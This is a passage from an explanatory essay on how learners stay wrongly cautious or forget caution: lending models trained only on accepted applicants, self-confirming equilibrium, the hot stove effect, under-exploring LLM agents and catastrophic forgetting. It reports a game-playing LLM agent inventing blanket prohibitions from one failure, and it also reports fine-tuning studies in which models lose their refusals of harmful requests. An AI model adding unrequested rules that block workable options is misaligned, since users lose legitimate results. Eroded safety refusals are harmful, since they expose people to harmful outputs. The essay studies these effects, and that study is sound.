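| Bank marketing | Linear | 50% | 164.23 | 74.64 |
| German credit | Logistic | 50% | 35.71 | 20.33 |
| Adult income | Logistic | 70% | 102.86 | 100.06 |
| Bank marketing | Logistic | 50% | 23.22 | 23.23 |

These results probably make the method look better than it is. The researchers tuned the size of the bonus for each dataset and cut-off, while the greedy learner has nothing to tune. A real bank would have to choose the bonus in advance. Jiang and colleagues also cite a study of spam filtering in which a greedy strategy did better than randomly overturning some of the filter's negative predictions.

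### Groups that disappear from the data

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) defines censoring as refusing every case of some kind in every round, so that none of them enters the training data. A lender that censors a group of applicants may be justified, since they might really default, but its data would look the same if they would have repaid.

In one of their simulations, a group made up 15 percent of the population, but the initial data included none of its members with good outcomes. The first model and every later one rejected the whole group. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one. On the data it had collected, the censoring system had an AUC of 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a system that started with representative data. On the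 full population, its AUC was 0.660, compared with 0.756 for the other system.

Censoring can also begin with recording errors. In another of their examples, 70 of 100 people in a group have good outcomes, but 40 percent of those are wrongly recorded as bad. That leaves only 42 recorded good outcomes, fewer than half, so the model refuses the group. Other causes include shifts in the population and temporary changes in policy. In one simulation, changing the approval criteria only in the first round shut a group out of all later rounds.

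Chien and colleagues connect this to the roughly 26 million "credit invisible" consumers in the United States, who cannot build a credit history without credit. Besides random approvals, they examine recourse, which means telling applicants what they could change to get approved. Recourse can bring a censored group back into the data, but it works best when the changes also make people more likely to repay. Otherwise, applicants may learn to meet the model's criteria without becoming better borrowers.

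### Retraining that ends at the wrong model

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, October 2026) extends the theory of performative prediction to selective labels. It proves that one round of retraining on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the true stable model as the allowed parameters permit. This can happen even when the population doesn't react to the model, in which case one round of retraining on every outcome would find the stable model.

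The paper's example has two kinds of applicants, all of whom repay. Nine-tenths are marked x = −1 and one-tenth x = 1. The model has one parameter, θ, ranging from 0 to a maximum B. It forecasts repayment with probability σ(θx), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns a score into a probability. The bank funds applicants whose score θx is at least 0, which means a forecast of at least 50 percent. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

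If the bank could see every outcome, it would choose θ = 0. Raising θ improves the forecasts for one-tenth of the applicants but worsens them for the other nine-tenths. At θ = 0 every score is 0, so the bank funds everyone.

Suppose the bank sees outcomes only for funded loans and starts with any θ above 0. It refuses everyone marked −1, so its data contain only applicants marked 1, all of whom repay. A higher θ is always better on those data, so retraining moves θ to B in one step. The table shows this for B = 5.

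| θ | Forecast for x = 1 | Forecast for x = −1 | Share funded | Loss on funded applicants | Loss on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 10% | 0.313 | 1.213 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 10% | 0.007 | 4.507 |

At θ = 5, the bank's forecasts for its own customers are almost perfect, and retraining returns the same model. But the bank refuses 90 percent of applicants, all of whom would have repaid. A bank that started at exactly θ = 0 would stay there, while one that started at θ = 0.001 would reach θ = 5 in one round.

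The example is deliberately extreme. The model is too simple to forecast repayment for everyone, and even its best version gives each applicant a 50 percent chance. Most lenders' models are more flexible. But the example shows that retraining on accepted cases doesn't always lead to a good model.

### Planning for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses the one thing the bank does know about refused applicants, which is their features. Let α be a refused applicant's unknown chance of repaying, and suppose the bank can establish that α is between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. The model's expected loss on this applicant is

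(1 − α) × (loss if the applicant defaults) + α × (loss if the applicant repays).

This is linear in α, so its maximum is at l or u. The method trains on the ordinary loss for funded applicants and on a smooth approximation of this worst case for refused ones. The smoothing keeps the strong convexity that the convergence theorem needs, but another condition of the theorem can still fail.

In the two-point example, a bank that knows nothing about the refused applicants has to use l = 0 and u = 1. Retraining with the worst-case loss then gives θ ≈ 0.105 instead of 5, which is close to the correct value. But the forecast for applicants marked −1 is about 47 percent, so the bank still refuses them all. Even a small error in the parameters can lead to wrong decisions for people near the cut-off. If the bank knew that at least 12 percent of the refused applicants would repay, the method would give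 exactly θ = 0 and the bank would fund everyone.

The paper's guarantee concerns the distance between parameters. For logistic regression, the gap between one round of robust retraining and one round with every outcome is at most

(R/γ) × (average of u − l over all applicants, counting funded ones as zero),

where R is an upper limit on the size of the features and γ is the strong convexity of the loss. If κ is the largest such gap for any deployed model, and the ratio ρ from the convergence theorem is below 1, repeated robust retraining ends up within κ/(1 − ρ) of the true stable model. For instance, if the bank refuses 30 percent of applicants, the bounds for them are 0.1 apart on average, and R/γ is 10, the gap per round is at most 0.3. With ρ = 0.5, the final distance is at most 0.6. The theorem does not show that the parameters settle, only that they stay within this distance.

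The method narrows the bounds by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose the chance changes by at most 2 percentage points for each point of credit score, and applicants with a score of 50 repay 60 percent of the time. Applicants with a score of 45 must then repay between 50 and 70 percent of the time. If the model doesn't change people's chances of repaying, the bounds for those the bank refuses can only tighten as it funds a wider range of people over the years. The paper also gives a version of the method for when the model does change those chances.

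### The lending experiment

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on American credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. After each round, credit scores rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the rest. The change was larger when the model's forecast was higher. The lender funded applicants with a forecast of at least 50 percent and incurred a penalty if average scores differed between Black and white applicants.

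The average distance between the bounds for refused applicants soon fell from 1 to about 0.1, and later to 0.08. The final parameters were 0.212 from those of the stable model, closer than with any rival method, and the loss was similar to that of a lender who saw every outcome. Training on accepted cases alone did worse. Adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference, because that data also lacked outcomes for refused applicants. Khorsandi and colleagues had shown that adding earlier data can help convergence when all outcomes are visible.

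The method requires a limit on how fast the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. The true limit in the simulation was 0.15, and the main results assumed that the lender knew it. Using a limit that was 50 percent too high increased the distance to 0.282 without noticeably changing the loss. Accepted cases alone can't reveal the limit, because two populations can have the same repayment chances among applicants the lender funds but different chances among those it refuses. An estimate from 2,000 applicants accepted at random was 0.287, and using it increased the distance to 0.363 and the loss by only 0.001.

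By the end of the simulation, the bounds put the refused applicants' average chance of repaying at roughly 16 to 24 percent. Most refusals were therefore reasonable, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method would help a large group of creditworthy applicants who had been refused. Jiang and colleagues' separate group would be especially hard to help. Its members resemble none of the funded borrowers, so the bounds on their chances of repaying would stay wide.

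### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists have studied a similar trap since the 1980s. In a Nash equilibrium, every player has correct beliefs about the other players' strategies. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that a performatively stable prediction corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of a game in which one player makes a prediction and the other responds with the probability that results from it.

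*Self-confirming equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) weakened the requirement about beliefs. Players must be right about what happens along the path of play, the sequence of moves that actually occurs, but they may be wrong about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes. They see nothing that contradicts their beliefs, so they have no reason to change their strategies. Formenti notes that Pierpaolo Battigalli had independently introduced the idea in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium" (*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, 2026).

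*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example about inflation. A policy maker values low unemployment at 2 points and low inflation at 1 point. Unemployment will be low whatever the policy, so low inflation would earn 3 points. But the policy maker wrongly believes that low inflation causes high unemployment, so expects only 1 point from it. High inflation earns 2 points, as expected, so the policy maker keeps choosing it and never tests the belief.

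They also estimate the losses from such ignorance in the ultimatum game, a laboratory experiment in which one player (the proposer) makes another (the responder) a take-it-or-leave-it offer for dividing a sum of money. A proposer who never asks for more can't learn whether the responder would accept a larger demand. By their estimate, proposers lost three to five times as much through this ignorance as responders knowingly gave up by refusing ungenerous offers. Subjects usually played only about ten rounds, so they had little chance to experiment.

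### What carries over to retraining

Lending is a close parallel. The bank's cut-off rule is its strategy, its model's predictions are its beliefs, and the funded loans are the path of play. If the model is right about funded applicants but wrongly predicts that a refused group would default, the bank's decisions make sense given its beliefs, and its loan records never contradict them.

Fudenberg and Levine point out that patient players will try unfamiliar moves because what they learn may help them later, whereas players who care only about the present won't. Ordinary retraining is like a player who cares only about the present, since it minimizes loss on the existing data and places no value on information that might improve later models. Formenti proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of self-confirming outcomes in a setting where players doubt their own models. For a bank,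 such feedback might be data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders.

Fudenberg and Levine treat chance as an extra player whose behaviour the others may have to learn. The idea can therefore apply even when applicants don't react to the bank, as in the two-point example.

The analogy is weaker when the model is too simple. Self-confirming equilibrium requires correct beliefs about everything on the path of play, but a fitted model may be wrong even about cases that appear constantly in its data. In the two-point example, a bank at θ = 0 sees every applicant repay and still forecasts 50 percent. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) fits this case better. Its players hold whichever belief best fits the observed data among those they consider possible, even if none of those is true. Their beliefs can then be wrong, and depend on their own actions, even if they keep experimenting.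 Lending to some refused applicants would provide the missing outcomes, but an overly simple model could still predict them wrongly.

A bank that retrains its model also has less freedom in what it believes about untried actions than players in a self-confirming equilibrium, who can believe almost anything about moves that nobody makes. The model uses the same parameters to forecast accepted and refused cases, so new loans to other people can change the forecast for a refused group. These loans might raise the forecast above the cut-off and end the trap by accident, or push it lower. Jiang and colleagues exclude this in their proof by giving the group features that nobody else has.

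A learner may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of the players in their model settles down, it does so at a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it may never settle.

Outside knowledge can break the trap in both settings. Fudenberg and Levine describe a stricter version of their equilibrium in which players know one another's payoffs and can work out how others would respond to untried moves. The inflation example doesn't meet this stricter definition, because a policy maker who understood what consumers wanted would realize that low inflation was safe. Valdrighi and colleagues' limit on how much similar applicants can differ serves the same purpose for a lender. If the calendar assistant knew that the manager had refused to move Monday meetings only because a colleague was in training, which the four rejections alone don't show, it could infer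 in April that she might now agree.

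## Why mistaken caution lasts longer than mistaken confidence

A greedy lender like the one Jiang and colleagues studied can underrate a group forever, but if it overrates one, the defaults soon correct the mistake. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold.

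Someone who has just moved to a new town might fall into it like this:

1. They eat once at each of several restaurants. Some of the meals are better than the restaurant's usual standard and some are worse.
2. They return to the places where the meal was good. If a good meal was a fluke, later meals reveal this and their opinion of the restaurant falls to about the right level.
3. They don't return to the places where the meal was bad. If a bad meal was a fluke, their opinion stays too low.

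After a year, they judge their regular restaurants accurately but underrate many of the others. They judged every meal fairly, so the bias doesn't come from pessimism.

Denrell and March argue that this kind of learning works against risky and new options in particular. A risky option is more likely to have a very bad first result, and a new method can look poor until people have practised it. A company that avoids both may seem timid or resistant to change even though it has only repeated what worked.

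### How a fair average becomes biased

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that a learner who tries an option less often after a bad start tends to underestimate it, even without abandoning it completely. In the paper's main example, an option's payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. The learner's final estimate is the simple average of all the samples.

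The expected value of this estimate is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of learners end up below zero.

Later samples dilute good early luck much more than bad early luck. Suppose the true average payoff is zero and two learners each start with two samples. The first learner's payoffs average 1, so they add up to 2. It takes ten more samples, which add nothing on average, so its expected final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. The second learner's payoffs average −1, and it takes only one more sample, so its expected final estimate is −2/3, or about −0.67.

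The table applies the same reasoning to all learners. Half of them belong in each row.

| First two samples | Their average, typically | Further samples | Weight of first two in final average | Expected final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.564 | 10 | 2/12 | 0.094 |
| Negative | −0.564 | 1 | 2/3 | −0.376 |

The mean of the last column is −0.141. If every learner took the same number of further samples, the two rows would cancel out. Plain averaging becomes biased because a learner's first results determine how much more data it collects. About 80 percent of the learners who start below zero stay there, while about 37 percent of those who start above zero end up below it.

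Denrell also gives a general formula. Let k be the number of first samples, h the number of further samples after a good start and l the number after a bad one. Let σ be the standard deviation of the payoffs, and c the cut-off between a good start and a bad one. For an option whose true mean is 0,

expected final average = −[σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k/2σ²).

With the cut-off at zero, the bias is proportional to the standard deviation σ, so the effect works against risky options. When σ is 5, the bias grows to −0.705. If the learner drops the option entirely after a bad start (l = 0), the bias in the original example grows from −0.141 to −0.235. If the learner cuts back only when the first average is below −1, the bias shrinks to −0.052, because an option with a true mean of 0 rarely starts that badly.

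The bias fades with long sampling because the average of many payoffs approaches the true mean. With 100 further samples after a bad start and 1,000 after a good one, the bias is only −0.005. But the extra samples have to include options that started badly. If the learner still takes only one more sample after a bad start but an unlimited number after a good one, the bias grows to −0.188, because the extra data remove the remaining overestimates, which had been offsetting some of the underestimates.

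Denrell proves that the direction of the bias doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Whenever a better first average leads to a larger second sample, the final average is too low in expectation. This also holds for learners who give more weight to recent payoffs. The bias reverses if the learner samples more after a bad start. A food inspector who returned mainly to restaurants that did badly on the first visit would tend to rate restaurants too highly.

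### Learners who allow for small samples

A learner that uses plain averages relies on an average of three payoffs as much as on an average of twelve. A Bayesian learner avoids this error by starting with a prior, a description of which values are likely before any data arrive, and moving away from it only as far as the evidence justifies.

In Denrell's Bayesian example, the options' true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the learner knows this. The sampling rule is the same as before. If each option's payoffs have a variance of 5, the learner's estimate is 3/8 of the observed average after three samples and 12/17, or about 71 percent, after twelve.

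The estimates of such Bayesian learners average exactly zero, the correct value. If a Bayesian learner expected more data to raise its estimate, it would already have raised the estimate, so choosing how much data to collect can't shift the estimate in a predictable direction.

Yet 57.7 percent of these learners end up with an estimate below zero, while only half of the options have a true value below zero. With a payoff variance of 1, the figure is 53.4 percent. Most of the negative estimates come from three samples and are therefore close to zero. Most of the positive ones come from twelve samples and can be larger, so fewer of them balance the negative ones. If the learners then rejected every option with a negative estimate, they would reject more than half of the options even though their estimates were unbiased on average.

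The estimates are also unbiased only on average over all options. With a payoff variance of 1, an exceptional option with a true value of 5 has an expected estimate of 2.5 after one sample, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero.

It is usually sensible to try poor-looking options less often, since many of them are poor. Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias, because the learner gives up on options less readily. However, such a learner also keeps choosing bad options for longer.

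### Experiments with people

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) studied this kind of learning with a computer game called BeanFest. In the first experiment, 88 students tried to survive in a world where the only food was beans, which varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, and eating a bad one took away 10. The players saw one bean at a time and learned its value only if they chose to eat it. Each of 36 beans appeared three times.

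In a test after the game, the students correctly classified 77 percent of the bad beans but only 61 percent of the good ones. Guessing would have given 50 percent. During the game, they had learned to eat fewer bad beans but had not started eating more good ones.

Players made mistakes because the beans were easy to confuse. Each bean's value was fixed, so nobody had an unlucky draw like the one in Denrell's example. A player who mistook a bad bean for a good one ate it and discovered the mistake, but a player who mistook a good bean for a bad one avoided it and kept believing it was bad.

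The second experiment, with 208 students, tested whether people learned the bad beans better because they pay more attention to losses. Half of the students learned a bean's value only if they accepted it, as before. The other half also saw what each rejected bean would have been worth. If attention to losses were the cause, both groups should have learned the bad beans better than the good ones. The first group did, by a wide margin, but the second group learned both equally well. Describing the game as one of winning points or of avoiding losing them made no difference.

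Two more experiments made players more or less willing to try beans:

| Condition | Beans accepted during the game | Gap between learning bad and good beans |
|---|---|---|
| Playing to gain points, with mazes about finding food | 69% | Smaller |
| Playing to avoid losses, with mazes about escaping predators | 56% | Larger |
| Good beans worth +10, bad beans −2 | 73% | Smaller |
| Good beans worth +2, bad beans −10 | 63% | Larger |

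The gap shrank when players tried more beans, as the hot stove effect predicts, but it didn't disappear in any of these conditions.

The players also showed a bias that missing feedback doesn't explain. They leaned towards calling new beans bad, even when a bean was equally similar to a known good bean and a known bad one. Players who got full feedback did this too. In ordinary life the two biases could reinforce each other, because a person who wrongly extends a bad experience to similar things will avoid those things and not discover the error.

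### Language-model agents that settle too early

Researchers have run similar tests on language-model agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions. In the experiments below, the agent learns from a record of earlier results in its prompt, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about an AI proposer that developers retrain on a reviewer's verdicts.

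In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent passed each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two partners. One partner was right 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Before each choice, the agent saw how often it had tried each partner and how often that partner had been right. The instructions also included a warning that a partner with few attempts might be underexplored.

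The researchers ran the test 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The agents usually settled on one partner within a few rounds and gave it nearly all the remaining questions, and in many runs they chose the worse partner. They favored one partner in much the same way when both were equally good. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other models.

Choi and colleagues measured how often an agent got stuck with the worse partner for only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a version of the experiment where one partner was right 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. In half of the runs, the model chose the worse partner in most of the last ten rounds, as would be expected of an agent that picked a partner at random at the start and never switched.

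They then gave the model a scoring formula that adds a bonus to a partner's success rate if the model has seldom tried that partner, much like the bonus in Jiang and colleagues' lending rule. This reduced the share of stuck runs to 23.3 percent. The share fell to zero when a separate program calculated the scores, so the remaining failures evidently came from the model's mistakes in calculating them.

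The hot stove effect doesn't account for all of this. When one partner was right only 10 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, Qwen2.5-7B often sent nearly every question to the worse one. It repeatedly received feedback that this partner had failed, so a lack of feedback can't have been the reason.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested whether early results can turn into prejudice. Models made 40 hires from four invented groups. Unknown to the models, every candidate had a 90 percent chance of succeeding in any job. An index measured how strongly hiring tied each group to one type of job, from 0 for an even spread to 2 for complete separation. Random hiring scored 0.25, human players 0.84 and the leading models an average of 1.39. Newer and larger models generally separated the groups more.

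Since almost every hire succeeded, a model lost very little by repeating its early choices. The result shows that the models explored less than people did, but not that this reduced their earnings. When the researchers cut the success rate to 10 percent, the models separated the groups less, though by varying amounts. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first.

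Making the models' output more random did little to reduce the separation. Explicitly asking for diversity reduced it most. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) similarly reports that models explore too little and that added randomness mainly changes how their behaviour looks, not their underlying strategy.

Comparisons of LLMs with people give mixed results. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The study distinguished random exploration from directed exploration, which means choosing an option because the player knows little about it.

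In a ten-round task with two options and fixed average payoffs, reasoning generally increased the models' directed exploration. OpenAI's o3-mini did more of it than the human participants. In a 300-round task with four options whose average payoffs drifted, even models with reasoning did much less directed exploration than people. Rechecking neglected options is especially important when payoffs drift, because a low estimate that was once correct can go out of date, as the calendar assistant's estimate for Monday meetings did.

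Models can also overreact to a single bad result. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options 100 times and showed them both payoffs after each choice. After a rare large loss, the models mostly avoided the risky option in the next round, but this reaction had almost vanished a round later. The models could see the risky option's payoffs even when they avoided it, so the experiment doesn't show how long they would have stayed away if those payoffs had been hidden.

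### When one failure becomes a rule

An agent that keeps written notes can turn a single bad result into a general prohibition. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in GemForge, one of its 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules. Players combine ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems. The agent used Claude Opus 5 and EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between rounds of play.

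The agent had tried only one fusion of higher-tier gems, jade with opal, and it had produced slag. By the fifth round, its instructions prohibited all fusions of second- or third-tier gems. This ruled out combinations it had never tested, including one that would have worked. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 in the first five rounds, out of a possible 791. Its score had stopped rising before the fifth round, so the prohibition didn't cause the plateau, but it did prevent one way of improving.

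In a separate run without EvoTest, Opus 5 responded to a failed fusion with the rule "never combine tier-3 gems". It then treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan that scored 426.

Li and colleagues use these cases to illustrate what can go wrong, not to show how often it happens. They also do not show that summarizing experience is worse than keeping complete records. With Opus 5, agents using EvoTest scored slightly higher on average than agents that kept complete records (51.3 against 48.2, where 100 is each game's reference score). With Kimi K3, the averages were equal, but agents with complete records improved by 16.9 points between the early and late rounds, while agents using EvoTest improved by 1.8.

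The study also measured how similar each player's actions were in consecutive rounds of the ten games that stayed the same from round to round. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents using Opus 5. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next round in 13 of 39 cases (33 percent), and agents did so in 52 of 238 (22 percent). The comparison favours people because it includes only the three highest-scoring human players in each game but pools the agents' runs across six methods, one of which kept no memory between rounds.

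## How a learner forgets the mistakes it avoids

In the hot stove effect, a learner stays cautious because it gets no new data about the options it avoids. In a neural network that keeps training, the same lack of data can make caution fade. Once the network avoids an action, it no longer gets examples of the bad results, and later training can incidentally change its estimate of the action enough that it tries the action again.

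This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material damages what it learned earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the general problem in 1989.

### Disasters that drop out of the data

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied the problem in deep Q-networks, a type of reinforcement learner best known at the time for playing Atari video games. A deep Q-network estimates the total future reward from each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It trains on samples from a replay buffer, a store of its recent experiences. Avoided disasters return as follows:

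1. The agent has a few disasters, and training lowers its estimates for the actions that led to them.
2. The agent avoids those actions, so its new experiences contain no disasters.
3. New experiences replace the old ones in the buffer until no disasters are left.
4. The network uses the same parameters to estimate safe and dangerous actions. Training on safe situations therefore also shifts its estimates for dangerous ones, and no example corrects them.
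5. Eventually a dangerous action looks attractive again. The agent takes it, has another disaster and relearns the lesson.

A bigger penalty doesn't help once the disasters have left the buffer. Keeping every experience only slows the forgetting. If 100 of an agent's first 10,000 experiences are disasters, they make up 1 percent of its data, but after a million more steps without a disaster they make up about 0.01 percent.

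An agent that kept a separate estimate for each situation in a table would not forget in this way, because changing one entry does not change the others. In Jiang and colleagues' proof, the bank's estimate for the separate group is like an entry in such a table.

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to show the problem in a simple form. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to the new height. If the player goes past either end, it falls off and the game ends. A good strategy is to move right when it is below a certain point and left when it is above that point.

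The deep Q-network quickly found a good strategy, but as training continued, it switched to always moving right and fell off the hill. In the safe part of the hill, higher ground always gives more reward, and a network training only on this part can easily predict even higher rewards past the edge.

The second test was Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top. A perfect strategy exists here too, but the network never stopped dropping the pole or running the cart off the screen, and its failures settled at a constant rate.

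### A permanent store of danger states

The remedy in the same paper is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a situation will soon lead to disaster. After each disaster, the agent adds the last few situations to a permanent store of danger states and the earlier ones to a separate store of safe states. The fear model trains on equal numbers from the two stores, so danger states remain half of its training data however rare disasters become. Keeping every danger state is practical because there are so few.

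The main network then trains towards a lower target for situations that the fear model considers dangerous:

target = reward + best estimated future value − λ × F(next situation),

where F is the fear model's estimate, between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Such a penalty could make an agent too cautious, so Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the agent can lose because of it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best strategy without the penalty spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. The best strategy under the penalty then earns, on average, at most λε less per step. This is because the original strategy would lose at most λε per step to penalties, and the new one must do at least as well after penalties are subtracted. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. A second theorem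 shows that the loss from an imperfect fear model's errors shrinks as the model trains on more examples.

The limit is much weaker when λ is large. The Adventure Seeker experiment used λ = 40, so if the best strategy spent even 2.5 percent of its time in danger states, the theorem would allow the loss of all reward. The theorem also offers little protection if a once-dangerous action becomes the right one. A permanent store would keep the calendar assistant away from Monday meetings in April, when the manager would welcome the change.

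In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the result depended on how many moves before a failure counted as danger states. When only the last five did, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing, because five moves were too few to save the pole. The researchers therefore extended the range to 20 moves.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, training the main network more often on stored disasters, but it did no better than the ordinary network. So in these games the agent needed both stored examples of disasters and a warning in the situations leading up to one, while it could still change course.

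The Atari results were more mixed. Each lost life counted as a disaster, and agents with a fear model scored higher than ordinary agents in all three games tested. They lost fewer lives in Asteroids but about as many in Seaquest. In Freeway, the ordinary agent never scored, so that comparison shows faster learning but provides little evidence about forgetting.

### Forgetting under supervision

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested more directly whether forgetting was the cause. An agent played the video game Pong while a human blocked it from moving its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, which the paper defined as a catastrophe. After about four hours, a program trained to imitate the human took over the blocking. The agent received a penalty for every blocked attempt, much as a proposer learns from rejections.

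The agent mastered the game but kept attempting the forbidden move about once every 80 games. To find out why, the researchers switched off learning in some tests. In others, they made the agent always choose its most probable action instead of picking at random according to its probabilities.

| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per game, learning on | Attempts per game, learning off |
|---|---|---|
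| At random, by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning reduced the agent's attempts at forbidden moves, but removing the randomness while learning continued did not. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of making a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. This suggests that the agent was forgetting which moves to avoid, although the evidence comes from one game and a small network.

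### Forgetting in language models

These game-playing networks learned one task from scratch, but a language model first learns from a huge body of text, and developers then train it further on particular tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from another source, such as human experts or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Data is on-policy if the current version of the model produced it.

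In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on models with up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on a test of general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks, including mathematics and safety, by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points and left the average on the other tasks almost unchanged.

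*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found the same pattern and attributed it to how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 20 percent, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning can remove C and keep the ratio of A to B, so the model answers A 75 percent of the time and B 25 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on answers that all say B pushes the model towards always answering B. One measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all answers, where p is an answer's old probability and q its new one. It is 0.22 for the reinforcement learning example and 1.61 if fine-tuning makes the model always answer B.

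In a small image-classification experiment, the KL divergence from the original model on the new task, calculated with p and q swapped, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. In language models it explained 71 percent. Shenfeld and colleagues also separated the effects of on-policy data and learning from wrong answers. A method that used only the model's own correct answers retained old skills about as well as one that also penalized wrong answers. Penalties for wrong answers, the closest thing here to rejections, therefore do not explain why the model kept its old skills.

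Later work weakened the case for on-policy data. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the general-knowledge experiment with different settings for supervised fine-tuning, including a lower learning rate, which makes each parameter update smaller. The model then learned the new task as well as it did with reinforcement learning and lost almost nothing elsewhere. On bar exam questions, though, an on-policy method still did better. It gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

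Reinforcement learning can also cause a lot of forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model that handles both images and text on five recent tasks in turn, from medical questions to financial charts. With a standard reinforcement learning method, its average score fell from 59.3 percent, measured just after training on each task, to 48.5 percent at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8 to 40.3 percent. Chen and colleagues had already seen reinforcement learning cause forgetting in a simulation when the new task was very different from what the model had already learned.

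### Behaviour that no longer appears in new data

Luo and colleagues also prove that the loss of performance on an old task is limited by how much the model's behaviour changes on that task's inputs. Staying close to the original model on new inputs therefore guarantees little about old ones unless the two are similar. Common reinforcement learning methods that penalize changes in behaviour measure them only on current data, and adding such a penalty did not consistently improve final scores across the three model sizes tested.

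This matters for a proposer that trains on its own recent proposals. Its data are on-policy, which may keep each update small, but they contain no suppressed proposals. If an update makes a suppressed proposal more attractive, the change will not appear in the new data.

The closest evidence comes from models that have learned to refuse harmful requests. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train two such models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders. On average, the share of harmful requests that the models complied with rose from 5.8 to 33.5 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1 to 68.7 percent for Mistral-7B. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 percent depending on the order.

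Llama also lost unnecessary caution. Its refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous fell from 72.4 percent to 12.3 percent after the three tasks. Forgetting removed good and bad refusals alike, since the new data reinforced neither.

The three tasks contained no harmful requests, but a calendar assistant that is reluctant to move the Monday meeting still deals with Mondays and gets approval for other changes to them. Training on those approvals might help preserve the reluctance, though none of these experiments tested that.

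How a model learned to be cautious may also affect how long the caution lasts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) taught some models to refuse with stock phrases and others to explain what was wrong with each request. They then trained all the models on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the percentage of responses to harmful requests that an AI judge rated as harmful.

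| Model | Stock refusals, before | Stock refusals, after | Specific responses, before | Specific responses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
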